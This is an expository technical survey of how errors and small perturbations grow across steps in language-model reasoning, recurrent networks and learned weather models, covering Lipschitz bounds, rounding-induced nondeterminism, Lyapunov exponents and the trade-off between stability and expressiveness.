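Li and colleagues tested the bound on three small language models, which they fine-tuned to carry out graph algorithms in text on 10-node graphs. One of the algorithms was Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths by repeatedly improving its distance estimates. The table compares the measured extra loss, or gap, with the bound.

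| Steps K | Qwen-1.5B: gap | Qwen-1.5B: bound | Llama-1B: gap | Llama-1B: bound | Gemma-2B: gap | Gemma-2B: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 3,300 | 0.09 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 54,000 | 0.48 | 35,000 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 550,000 | 1.21 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 1.84 | 4.3 million | 2.11 | 320,000 |

For Qwen, the bound is six to nine times the gap, and both grow about tenfold between two and five steps. Results for Qwen were similar on three other graph algorithms over up to six steps. For the other two models, the bound at five steps is about 150,000 and 2.3 million times the gap, and it grows much faster than the gap does. For Llama, the bound rises about 1,300-fold while the gap rises 37-fold.

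Most of the excess comes from the remainder, which depends on how quickly the Jacobian can change. Li and colleagues estimate that rate at about 6 for Qwen and over 3,000 for Llama. But the first-order term alone is 50,000 for Llama at five steps, about 27,000 times the gap.

The results suggest only that errors in these models grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, K. Four values per model are too few to tell whether the growth is exponential or follows a power of K. The amplification factor also does not rank tasks by the size of their gaps. On Qwen at five steps, the summed factors were 34 for Dijkstra, 70 for Prim and 177 for Bellman-Ford, but the gaps fell from 2.3 to 2.1 to 1.8.

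The measured values are not strict upper bounds, because the theorem needs the largest norm over all inputs and Li and colleagues used the largest in their dataset. They also replaced the chosen token with an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so that they could compute derivatives. This average changes smoothly as one token overtakes another as the most probable, whereas a model generating text would switch abruptly between them.

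Some trained models do contract. Li and colleagues also studied one-layer transformers that learn to carry out gradient descent, one update per step, to fit a linear function to examples. They prove that after training, each step's Jacobian is close to I − (η/n)XXᵀ, where X holds the n example inputs and η is the learning rate. If the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n lie between 0.2 and 2 and η is 0.4, each step shrinks an error by at least 8 percent. The task explains much of this stability, because gradient descent with a suitable learning rate moves towards the same solution from any starting point, whereas a running sum carries every earlier error forward in full.

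### Rounding as a very small perturbation

Every computation on a graphics processor (GPU) contains small rounding errors, which provide a natural test of sensitivity. Many language models run in a format called bf16, which stores only 7 bits of a number's fractional part. Just above 1, the next number it can represent is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again when we add 0.0027.

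The order of such additions depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of inputs the system processes together. So the same model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. This numerical difference led the runs to write different words, and each then continued from a different text.

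In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often changing only the batch size changes the tokens a model generates. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters continued film-review sentences, text messages and questions for 20 tokens under greedy decoding. Fp16 and fp32 are more precise number formats than bf16.

| Format | Bits for the fractional part | Different first token | Different token at position 20 |
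|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 2.1% | 25% |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| fp32 | 23 | none | none |

Changing the batch size moved the models' internal activations by 0.5 to 1.3 percent in bf16. Where both formats could be compared, the shift in fp16 was about an eighth as large, which matches fp16's three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8). The share of tokens that differed also fell in fp16, by a factor of five to seven.

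We would expect this if near-ties of every width are about equally common. A perturbation can reverse only near-ties narrower than the shift it causes, so halving the perturbation halves the number of reversals. Each remaining reversal still produces as large a jump, so a strict Lipschitz condition fails. But a condition like the probabilistic version from domain adaptation may hold, since it only limits the share of inputs that violate a constant.

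Errors also need not grow from token to token to produce these figures, because each new token is another chance to meet a near-tie. If each token had a constant 2.1 percent chance of flipping, about 35 percent of runs would have separated after 20 tokens and half within 33. The measured 25 percent at 20 tokens is lower partly because separated runs can still have the same token at that position.

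Khatri found almost no amplification within a single pass through the network. The difference between two runs grew by a median factor of 1.01 per block of layers, and deep blocks were 1.6 times as noisy as the third block. Jaca and colleagues measured spectral norms above 1 for the attention layers throughout a different model. The two results are compatible because a spectral norm measures a layer's amplification only in the direction it amplifies most, and rounding errors point in many directions.

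### Different words, same answer?

Yuan and colleagues studied the effect on scores by running four models in twelve configurations, varying the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size, again with greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviations across configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

| | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
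| Accuracy on AIME 2024, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Length of answers to AIME 2024, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500, in percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Length of answers to MATH500, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, over 90 percent of the solutions in bf16 differed somewhere between configurations, but the score barely changed. Even in fp32, 2.2 percent of the solutions differed, because a long text has many points where two candidate tokens can be nearly tied. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, varied much less on AIME in bf16, by 1.71 points in score and 211 tokens in output length.

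A score can stay steady across configurations while many individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong largely cancel changes from wrong to right. If a separate coin toss in each configuration decided whether each of 108 of the 500 MATH500 answers was right, the standard deviation of the score would also be 1.04 points. Counting the changed answers requires comparing them problem by problem.

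Khatri made such a comparison for probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, for instance to detect spam. Changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. During generation, 0.12 to 0.15 percent of verdicts changed when two runs had produced the same tokens, and 12.9 percent changed when the tokens differed. The second figure may be as low as it is because the probes were classifying the original message, which had not changed.

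Rounding does not seem to make the model worse on average. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens from the DeepSeek model and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation across six configurations was 0.37 points in bf16 and 0.74 in fp32, so the remaining variation is probably chance. The rounding errors affect which solution the model writes, and a single greedy run produces just one of many possible ones.

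A bound on the distance between two texts can be large while the risk hardly changes; for example, two correct proofs may have few words in common. The relevant distance is between the results that later steps use, but there is no general way to measure it in free text.

### Does longer reasoning dampen a change in the prompt?

Rewording a prompt is a much larger perturbation than rounding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, conclude that more reasoning steps reduce its effect, though never to zero. They represent the prompt by a vector x and the state of the reasoning after step k by h_k, with

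h_1 = f(0, x) and h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x).

They assume that f has Lipschitz constant γ in the state and C in the prompt, and that γ is below 1. If the prompt changes by δ, their theorem bounds the change in the final state by

(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest possible ratio between the change in h_1 and the change in the prompt. Wang and colleagues state that this bound falls as K grows.

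It rises. Both versions of the first step start from the same state, 0, so h_1 can change by at most C · ‖δ‖, and A is at most C. We can rewrite the factor in front of ‖δ‖ as

C/(1 − γ) − (C/(1 − γ) − A) · γ^K.

Since A ≤ C ≤ C/(1 − γ), the bracket is never negative. As K grows, γ^K shrinks, so less is subtracted and the bound rises towards C/(1 − γ). With C = A = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, with a limit of 2.

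Wang and colleagues are right that a changed prompt still has some effect after infinitely many steps, because every step reads the prompt again. Contraction weakens the differences carried over from earlier steps, but each step adds a new one. However, C/(1 − γ) is the largest value of the bound, not the smallest.

The bound can rise even when the effect itself does not. For f(h, x) = 0.5h + x, a change of 1 in the prompt changes the state by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. For f(h, x) = x − 0.5h, which has the same two Lipschitz constants, the changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, eventually settling at about 0.67. The assumptions therefore do not determine whether longer reasoning helps.

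To check that γ is below 1, Wang and colleagues treated the bound as an equation and fitted it to data from four models and three sets of questions. The twelve fitted values range from 0.014 to 0.896. But a least-squares fit estimates something like the typical stretch rather than the largest. Distances that level off as K grows also tend to produce a fitted γ below 1, whatever makes them level off. The values for Llama3.1-8b and Qwen3-8b on the science questions of GPQA are 0.014 and 0.015. Taken literally, these values mean that a reasoning step keeps only about 1.5 percent of any difference in the step before it, which is hard to believe of a calculation that builds on earlier results.

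The experiments deserve separate attention. For each model and set of questions, Wang and colleagues collected 11 to 29 prompts and answered every question with each of them. They measured the spread of the answers by

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M,

where pᵢ is the share of prompts that led to answer i and M is the number of prompts. The measure is 0 if all answers agree and 1 if all differ. On the mathematics problems it averaged 0.475 for Llama2-7b and 0.097 for Qwen3-8b. With the 13 prompts used for Qwen3-8b, the second figure corresponds roughly to one prompt that disagrees with the other twelve.

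The spread generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. In a further test, Wang and colleagues told the models to reason in exactly K steps, for K from 1 to 16. The models did not always use K steps, so the plot shows the spread against the number they actually used. The spread fell at first and then levelled off.

Longer reasoning may well have caused some of this. However, the main curves pool all models and questions, and the models trained to reason at length were also the most accurate. An accurate model is almost automatically consistent, because each question has only one right answer. Even in the test with instructions, sorting by the actual number of steps brings back part of this problem. A cleaner test would compare the instructed lengths directly, with the model and question held fixed. If longer reasoning does help there, a likely reason is that the model has time to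 correct mistakes, so different paths end at the same answer. The contraction bound does not describe that process.

### Lyapunov exponents

Physicists measure sensitivity by the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two very close trajectories separate. If their distance is d₀ at the start and d_t after t steps, the exponent is

λ = (1/t) · log(d_t/d₀),

in the limit of a tiny d₀ and a large t. The distance then grows by a factor of about e^λ per step. With λ = 0.1, it grows about 148-fold over 50 steps. A positive exponent in a system that stays within bounds is a standard sign of chaos, while a negative one means that small differences die out.

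The Lyapunov exponent can't exceed the logarithm of a step's Lipschitz constant, but it may be much lower because it averages error growth along one trajectory. A negative exponent therefore guarantees little about the worst case. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number has slope 0 almost everywhere, so its exponent is minus infinity even though its output jumps.

Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the prompt embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and generated text with greedy decoding. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs first chose identical tokens and differed only in their activations, where the difference sometimes shrank. The distance between the runs jumped once they chose different tokens. An exponential curve generally fitted these data poorly, and the fitted exponent could be negative before the jump and positive after it. Jaca and colleagues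 acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate, and propose the number of tokens before the first difference as an alternative measure.

The structure of a transformer explains why the disturbance does not grow steadily before the jump. As long as the tokens match, each new token enters both runs with the same embedding, so the original disturbance can reach it only through the network's layers. Any path from the prompt to an output therefore passes through at most as many blocks as the model has, however many tokens lie in between. Until a token differs, there is no chain of repeated multiplications to produce exponential growth.

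Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With intermediate windows, the two runs never separated, because the disturbed prompt had left the window before any token flipped, but with windows large enough to keep the prompt, they eventually did. These data show that the model is sensitive to the disturbance, but they don't establish chaos in the strict sense, because repeated chances to flip a near-tie between tokens would produce the same pattern.

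Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use a Lyapunov exponent to predict how long a chain can be before noise overwhelms it. If Ψ is the tolerated error and σ² the noise added per step, the predicted limit is

log(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²) / (2λ).

For Ψ/σ² = 100, this gives 100 steps as λ approaches 0 but only about 16 for λ = 0.1, so an accurate prediction requires an accurate λ. The paper sets the rate at each step to a linear function of attention entropy with calibrated coefficients, rather than measuring λ from trajectories that separate. Attention entropy is high when attention is spread over many tokens, but spread-out attention need not amplify errors. A fixed, equal average over 100 tokens has the highest possible entropy and passes on only 1 percent of an error in one of them. Attention entropy is therefore not evidence about error growth, though it may still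 be useful for deciding when a model should stop and summarise its work.

Lyapunov exponents make more sense when a model feeds its internal state back into itself without choosing a token in between. Tomihari and Karakida studied attention layers that update a continuous state this way, training them to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 rounds. The most accurate models had exponents close to 0, the largest being about 0.1. At that rate, small differences grow roughly fivefold over 16 rounds. A variant whose weights force the state to settle had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

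These networks lacked several parts of a normal language model, such as the feed-forward layers and information about word order. Also, an exponent near 0 may accompany good training without causing it. Even so, the most stable networks were not the best at the task. A Sudoku solver must let a digit affect distant cells, and a network that damps every difference would also damp that information.

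## Making steps less sensitive, and the price

The most direct way to make a model less sensitive is to limit the spectral norms of its weight matrices. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) choose a limit before training and enforce it after every update. One of their methods, spectral normalisation, scales a whole matrix down until its norm meets the limit. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly reduces the stretching in directions where the matrix stretches too much.

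The architecture has to change as well. An ordinary transformer block adds its output to its input, so even a block with constant 1 can double distances, and twelve such blocks can multiply them by 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues instead use a weighted average. With N layers, the new state is (N − 1)/N times the old state plus 1/N times the block's output, which has constant 1 whenever the block does. They also remove the normalisation layers, and they scale attention scores down further than usual so that attention has constant 1 for inputs of size 1.

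The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on text from the internet.

| Largest norm allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| no limit (ordinary baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

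Matching the baseline required four times as much text and gave a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. The bound is this large because two matrices of norm 16 in one block can together stretch distances 256-fold, and these factors multiply across blocks. Attention's Lipschitz constant also depends on the maximum size of its inputs, which rises from layer to layer.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

The bound is an upper limit on the true Lipschitz constant, so the model could be far less sensitive than that. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that it operates far from the worst case. That is plausible, but a model with small activations can still be very sensitive to changes in its input. For example, rounding a number between 0 and 1 always gives 0 or 1, but rounding has no Lipschitz constant because an arbitrarily small change near 0.5 can switch the result from 0 to 1.

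Small activations limit how much the activations can change when one text replaces another. If every activation lies between −160 and 160, no entry can change by more than 320. Replacing a token with one whose embedding is 0.5 away then stretches the distance by at most a factor of 640. Only much smaller changes, which correspond to no text, could be stretched more. The bound of 160 comes from a single batch of 393,000 tokens, so other texts might produce larger activations.

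A bound of 10 can mislead in the other direction. As Newhouse and colleagues mention, dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L reduces that constant to 1. The most probable token stays the same. In exact arithmetic, we could divide the third model's scores by 10²⁶³ to get a bound of 10 with an accuracy of 39.5 percent, but its probabilities would be almost uniform. The first model's low accuracy therefore comes from the limits on every layer, not from the bound of 10.

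Even if the true constant were 10 per step, errors could grow by a factor of 10²⁰ over 20 steps. None of these models has a useful guarantee for a long chain.

Smaller tasks gave better results. A transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60 percent accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a public baseline that may have been poorly tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two image classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and about 7,619. Both labelled about 45 percent of unaltered images correctly, but the one with the lower bound was less sensitive, keeping more of its accuracy as an attacker made larger changes to the images.

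### Fewer steps and coarser weights

Li and colleagues try to reduce the amplification factor for a whole chain, which sums the products of Jacobian norms over all paths an error can take. Their training algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a random share of the intermediate steps in each worked solution and drops the rest. An error then has fewer paths to the end.
- It rounds the weights to between one and four bits whenever it computes the loss, but applies the updates to a precise copy. Rounding acts like noise in the weights, so training favours weights for which such noise does little harm. Li and colleagues hypothesise that this also lowers the input Jacobians.

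They fine-tuned Qwen-1.5B on 2,000 examples for each of seven tasks. Five tasks are graph algorithms, and two are puzzles that require tracking a value through a series of rules. The table compares their algorithm's accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of five other training methods on each task.

| Task | Best alternative | Li and colleagues | Best alternative, inputs 10% longer | Li and colleagues, inputs 10% longer |
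|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 74.5 | 76.2 | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| Bellman-Ford | 75.6 | 80.3 | 47.2 | 50.1 |
| Prim | 64.1 | 66.2 | 39.3 | 42.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 86.5 | 88.3 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Depth-first search | 72.6 | 74.4 | 32.6 | 35.4 |
| Cyclic puzzle | 89.3 | 94.1 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| Symmetry puzzle | 60.8 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 59.1 |

Li and colleagues report average gains of 3.5 percent, and 8.2 percent on the longer inputs. These appear to be relative gains, because the differences in the table average 2.6 and 3.5 percentage points. The algorithm scored higher on every task, but each test had only 200 examples, so a lead of 1.8 points is about four examples.

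Accuracy on all five graph tasks fell below 25 percent for every method when inputs were 20 percent longer. Longer inputs add steps and make each step less like those in training. Lower amplification does not help much once the individual steps are wrong.

Performance fell by 4.3 percent without shortened solutions and by 3.2 percent without rounded weights. On the two puzzles, the best setting kept all the steps, so the improvement there came from the rounded weights alone.

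Both parts of the algorithm trade lower amplification for larger errors per step. Shortening the solutions cut the amplification factor 92-fold for Dijkstra and 181-fold for Prim, but each remaining step had to do more work and became less accurate, so an intermediate number of steps gave the lowest loss. Li and colleagues also found that models trained with more intermediate steps need fewer examples. The effect of rounding depends on the task:

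| Task | Bits per weight | Amplification factor | Sum of errors per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 32 | 34.4 | 1.8 | 73.1% |
| Dijkstra | 1 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 76.2% |
| Bellman-Ford | 32 | 177.0 | 2.3 | 75.3% |
| Bellman-Ford | 4 | 166.7 | 1.8 | 80.3% |
| Bellman-Ford | 1 | 143.6 | 3.6 | 69.6% |

The trade-off was worthwhile for Dijkstra, but for Bellman-Ford the setting with the lowest amplification was also the least accurate. The best Bellman-Ford setting gained five points, but it reduced amplification by only 6 percent, while errors per step fell by about a fifth. Much of the gain therefore probably came from more accurate steps rather than greater stability.

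### Returning part of the input at every iteration

A recurrent-depth model applies the same block many times to an internal state before it produces any output. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, studies a design that mixes a share β of the encoded prompt u back into the state at every iteration. With T for the block and z_k for the state,

z_{k+1} = βu + (1 − β) · T(z_k).

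Let T have Lipschitz constant L. Suppose we change the prompt so that u moves by ε, and that the two starting states are also at most ε apart. The distance d_k between the two runs then satisfies

d_{k+1} ≤ βε + (1 − β)L · d_k.

For L = 1.2 and β = 0.3, this is d_{k+1} ≤ 0.3ε + 0.84 · d_k. The bound rises from ε to 1.14ε, 1.26ε and 1.36ε, and levels off where d = 0.3ε + 0.84d, which gives d = 0.3ε/0.16 = 1.875ε. A distance below that value can never rise above it, because 0.3ε + 0.84 · 1.875ε is again 1.875ε. In general, whenever L is above 1 and (1 − β)L is below 1, the sensitivity is at most

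β / (1 − (1 − β)L)

for any number of iterations. Without the returned input, 50 iterations with L = 1.2 could multiply a difference by about 9,100. The bound is exact, since the block T(z) = 1.2z approaches it.

The factor 1 − β = 0.7 makes the step stable. A step that multiplied differences between states by 1.2 now multiplies them by 0.84. Adding βu keeps information about the prompt in the state, which repeated shrinking would otherwise erase, and doesn't affect how differences between states grow or shrink. The factor 1 − β also limits the effect of the block's own errors. If T is off by at most e at each iteration, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.7e/0.16, or about 4.4e.

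Existing models often use a simpler form, x_{k+1} = S(u + x_k). Pethick shows that this is the same update with β = 1/2, z = (u + x)/2 and T(z) = S(2z). The condition then requires T to have a Lipschitz constant below 2. Because T doubles its input before applying S, its constant is twice that of S, so the block S must have a constant below 1 and cannot be expanding.

Returning the input changes where the state settles. Repeating T(z) = 0.5z + 3 leads to 6, which T leaves unchanged. With u = 0 and β = 0.3, the state settles at about 3.23 instead. Pethick removes this bias by letting β shrink slowly, as 1/log(k + 3), but the proof then requires L to be at most 1. These results provide either a guarantee for a slightly expanding block or an unbiased end state, but not both.

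Either guarantee requires a known constant for the block, which again means limiting the weights. Pethick derives such limits and an update rule based on them, which lowered the validation loss of small looped language models by 0.012 to 0.027. Those tests did not measure how errors grew. The theory applies only while the state remains continuous, so it does not cover the jumps when a model picks a token.

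### Fewer near-ties between tokens

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, train models to produce fewer of the near-ties that a change in batch size can reverse. They add a penalty to the usual loss,

max(0, m − gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two highest scores. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches the margin m. It applies to the model's own two leading tokens, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version raised the score of the correct token instead and created new near-ties, because a token ranked third or seventh often rose just far enough to meet the leader.

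They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shift in the gap that batching causes, because the leading score may fall and the second may rise by that amount. This counts the movement twice, since the percentile already measures the change in the gap. Still, the doubled value gave the best trade-off between near-ties and prediction quality in four of the first six models they tested.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty:

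| Margin, as a multiple of the percentile | Flipped tokens in 256 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 197 | 35.9% |
| 0.5 | 177 | 34.7% |
| 1 | 139 | 33.5% |
| 2 | 128 | 33.1% |

With the largest margin, the share of answers that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Independent flips explain these figures without any growth of errors. If 197 flips fall at random on 256 answers, about 46 percent of the answers have none, and with 128 flips about 61 percent have none. The measured shares of unchanged answers are 46 and 62 percent.

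The remaining flips occurred at the same median gap as before, 0.125. The penalty makes near-ties rarer, but it does not prevent them or reduce the rounding error. A smaller share of inputs therefore lies close to a jump, but the jump itself is unchanged. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming problems, and GPT-2 and Pythia models did not gain from the doubled margin.

### Some tasks require sensitivity

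Low sensitivity is not always desirable. Suppose two prompts are a distance a apart and their correct answers are b apart. A procedure that comes within η of the correct answer on both must give answers at least b − 2η apart, so its overall Lipschitz constant is at least

(b − 2η)/a.

A procedure that decides exactly whether a number is at least 0.5 must output 0 for 0.499 and 1 for 0.501. These inputs are 0.002 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 500. If each answer may be off by up to 0.1, the constant must still be at least 400.

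If each of K steps has Lipschitz constant L and takes only the previous step's output as input, the constants multiply, so Lᴷ must be at least 500. L must then be at least 1.86 for 10 steps and 1.13 for 50. Contractions have constants below 1, so their product can't reach 500, however many steps there are.

A procedure can also reread the prompt at every step. If each step has Lipschitz constant C in the prompt and γ below 1 in the previous state, the overall constant can come close to C/(1 − γ), which is the limit of Wang and colleagues' bound. With γ = 0.9, the steps shrink earlier errors and can still separate the two inputs, as long as C is above 50. Sensitivity to the prompt is less dangerous because the correct trajectory and the procedure's own trajectory share the same prompt. The procedure's mistakes enter through the state, and each step shrinks differences in the state.

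### Parity and carried digits

Parity is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Suppose a procedure reads the bits once, in order, and updates its state with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9. If we flip the first of 50 bits, the resulting difference in the state shrinks over the remaining 49 updates to at most 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 percent, of its original size. The flip changes the correct answer, so the final readout would have to magnify that difference at least about 175 times to restore it to its original size.

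Contraction can preserve the information. The rule s → (s + bit)/2 stores each successive bit as a binary digit of s. But after 50 steps, the first bit contributes only 2⁻⁵⁰, and a small error in the state hides it. With limited precision and a stable readout, such a procedure fails on long enough strings.

A related limit applies to recurrent networks that update their state by multiplication and addition. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that if the multipliers are never negative, such a network cannot recognise parity at every length in finite precision. On a long string of ones, its activations converge and stop depending on whether the number of ones is odd or even. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) extends the result to networks that multiply by more general matrices. These theorems also cover multipliers of 1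 or more, so avoiding contraction is not enough, because the state also has to alternate.

A single number can track parity if it changes sign at every one and stays the same at every zero. Both updates have Lipschitz constant 1, so parity requires steps that preserve differences but none that amplify them. Rotating a point by 120 degrees at every one counts the ones modulo three in the same way. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), earlier work showed that products of suitable simple matrices can learn any pattern that a finite-state machine can recognise.

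Short strings are less of a problem. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) trained networks on parity for sequences of length 20. With a linear recurrent update, models with one or two layers failed, but those with four or eight came close to zero error. Distance-preserving steps also lose little expressive power compared with contractions. For every contractive recurrent network, *Input-Output Equivalence of Unitary and Contractive RNNs* (2019) constructs one with a distance-preserving weight matrix, twice as many state variables and the same outputs.

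Carrying a digit raises the same difficulty. In 99,999 + 1, the carry from the last column passes through every other column and determines the first digit of the result. Where a column's two digits sum to 9, the new carry equals the old one, so the step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A constant of 0.9 would shrink the difference between a carry and no carry from 1 to 0.59 over five columns, and to 0.005 over fifty.

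### Unstable steps with a stable result

Algorithms that branch can also give reliable final results when their individual steps are unstable. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest distances in a network by repeatedly visiting the nearest unvisited node. If two nodes are almost equally near, a small error in the length of one link can reverse their order, and the written steps that follow may look quite different. But the final distances stay nearly right, because a small error in a link's length changes the shortest distance only slightly, even if it changes which path is shortest.

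A condition on every step would rule out this algorithm, although its result is stable. A bound that multiplies the sensitivities of the steps does not account for both orders leading to nearly the same answer. Training a model to choose its next node less abruptly could move it away from a correct method.

### Weather models that are too stable

In the atmosphere, smaller disturbances grow faster. In theory, even a vanishingly small one reaches its full effect after a finite time, so the true change in the weather over that time has no Lipschitz constant. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. When Selz and Craig (2023) started a learned model from slightly different conditions, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, the differences instead grew only slowly. They tested further models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models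 simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026). One group showed no accelerated growth, and another showed it only because of numerical noise.

These models are nevertheless accurate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both facts to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They compared four versions of the model Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead and use each prediction as the next input. The 24-hour version amplified small differences slowly, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the 1-hour version, which amplified differences much faster.

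The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps per day, so its errors have more chances to accumulate, which could explain part of its shorter range. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, so some of its sensitivity was unrealistic.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test on Lorenz 96, an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss but different data. In a network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, errors grew at about one eighth of the true rate. A network trained on the full data came fairly close to the true rate, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about 7 times worse. In networks trained without the fast variables, error growth mostly stayed slow even with the shortest steps, so the number of steps cannot fully explain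 the slow growth.

A learned model can apparently capture the average influence of small-scale processes without the errors they cause. This low sensitivity is an advantage for forecasting large weather systems but a defect for studying the atmosphere. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained to run backwards could reconstruct the weather 6.5 days into the past, although running the true physics backwards makes errors grow very rapidly.

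Low sensitivity also matters for estimates of uncertainty, because forecasters base these on how far a set of slightly different forecasts drifts apart. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, examined four models that add random noise to produce such sets. In all four, the differences spread to larger scales over time, as they should. At scales of about 400 kilometres, one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of the spread of a conventional forecast and did not catch up. The other three started at full spread, so they had no room to show rapid growth there. All the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021, so the results might differ in other weather.

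### Keeping the sensitivity a task needs

One way to keep a stability condition despite these examples is to choose a distance that suits the task. The sums 99,999 + 0 and 99,999 + 1 differ in one digit of the input, but all six digits of the result change, from 099,999 to 100,000. Addition therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 6 if distance is the number of differing digits, but a constant of 1 in each number if distance is the difference in value. Similarly, a weather forecaster can compare only large-scale patterns and ignore the position of each gust. But the distance must also suit the later steps. If a later step reads only the first digit, two results that are close in value can still give it different inputs.

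Another option is to require stability only near the states the procedure visits. For parity, let the state h become tanh(3h) when the input bit is 0 and −tanh(3h) when it is 1, where tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. The two valid states are about 0.995 and −0.995. Near them, the slope is about 0.03 in size, so a step removes 97 percent of a small error. At h = 0 the slope is 3 in size, which keeps the two valid states apart, but the procedure gets there only if it makes a large mistake. Even with an error of 0.2 at every step, the state stays within 0.22 of its correct value for strings of any length. With the plain sign change, which has Lipschitz constant 1 everywhere, errors of 0.2 could add up to 1 after five steps and erase the answer.

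*Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020) used a similar idea for networks that process an image in repeated rounds. It penalised expansion only around the state where the network settles. A stronger penalty made the networks more stable but limited what they could compute, and the best penalty strength depended on the task.

A sensitive task can also be split into less sensitive steps. This works well for parity because each intermediate result has only two valid values, so the procedure can round to the nearest one before an error grows. Checking or voting on intermediate answers serves the same purpose in a language model. Without gaps between valid values, splitting only spreads the sensitivity across the steps. Ten steps, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1.86, can together separate 0.499 from 0.501, but the last nine can still multiply an error in the first step's output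 by about 270.
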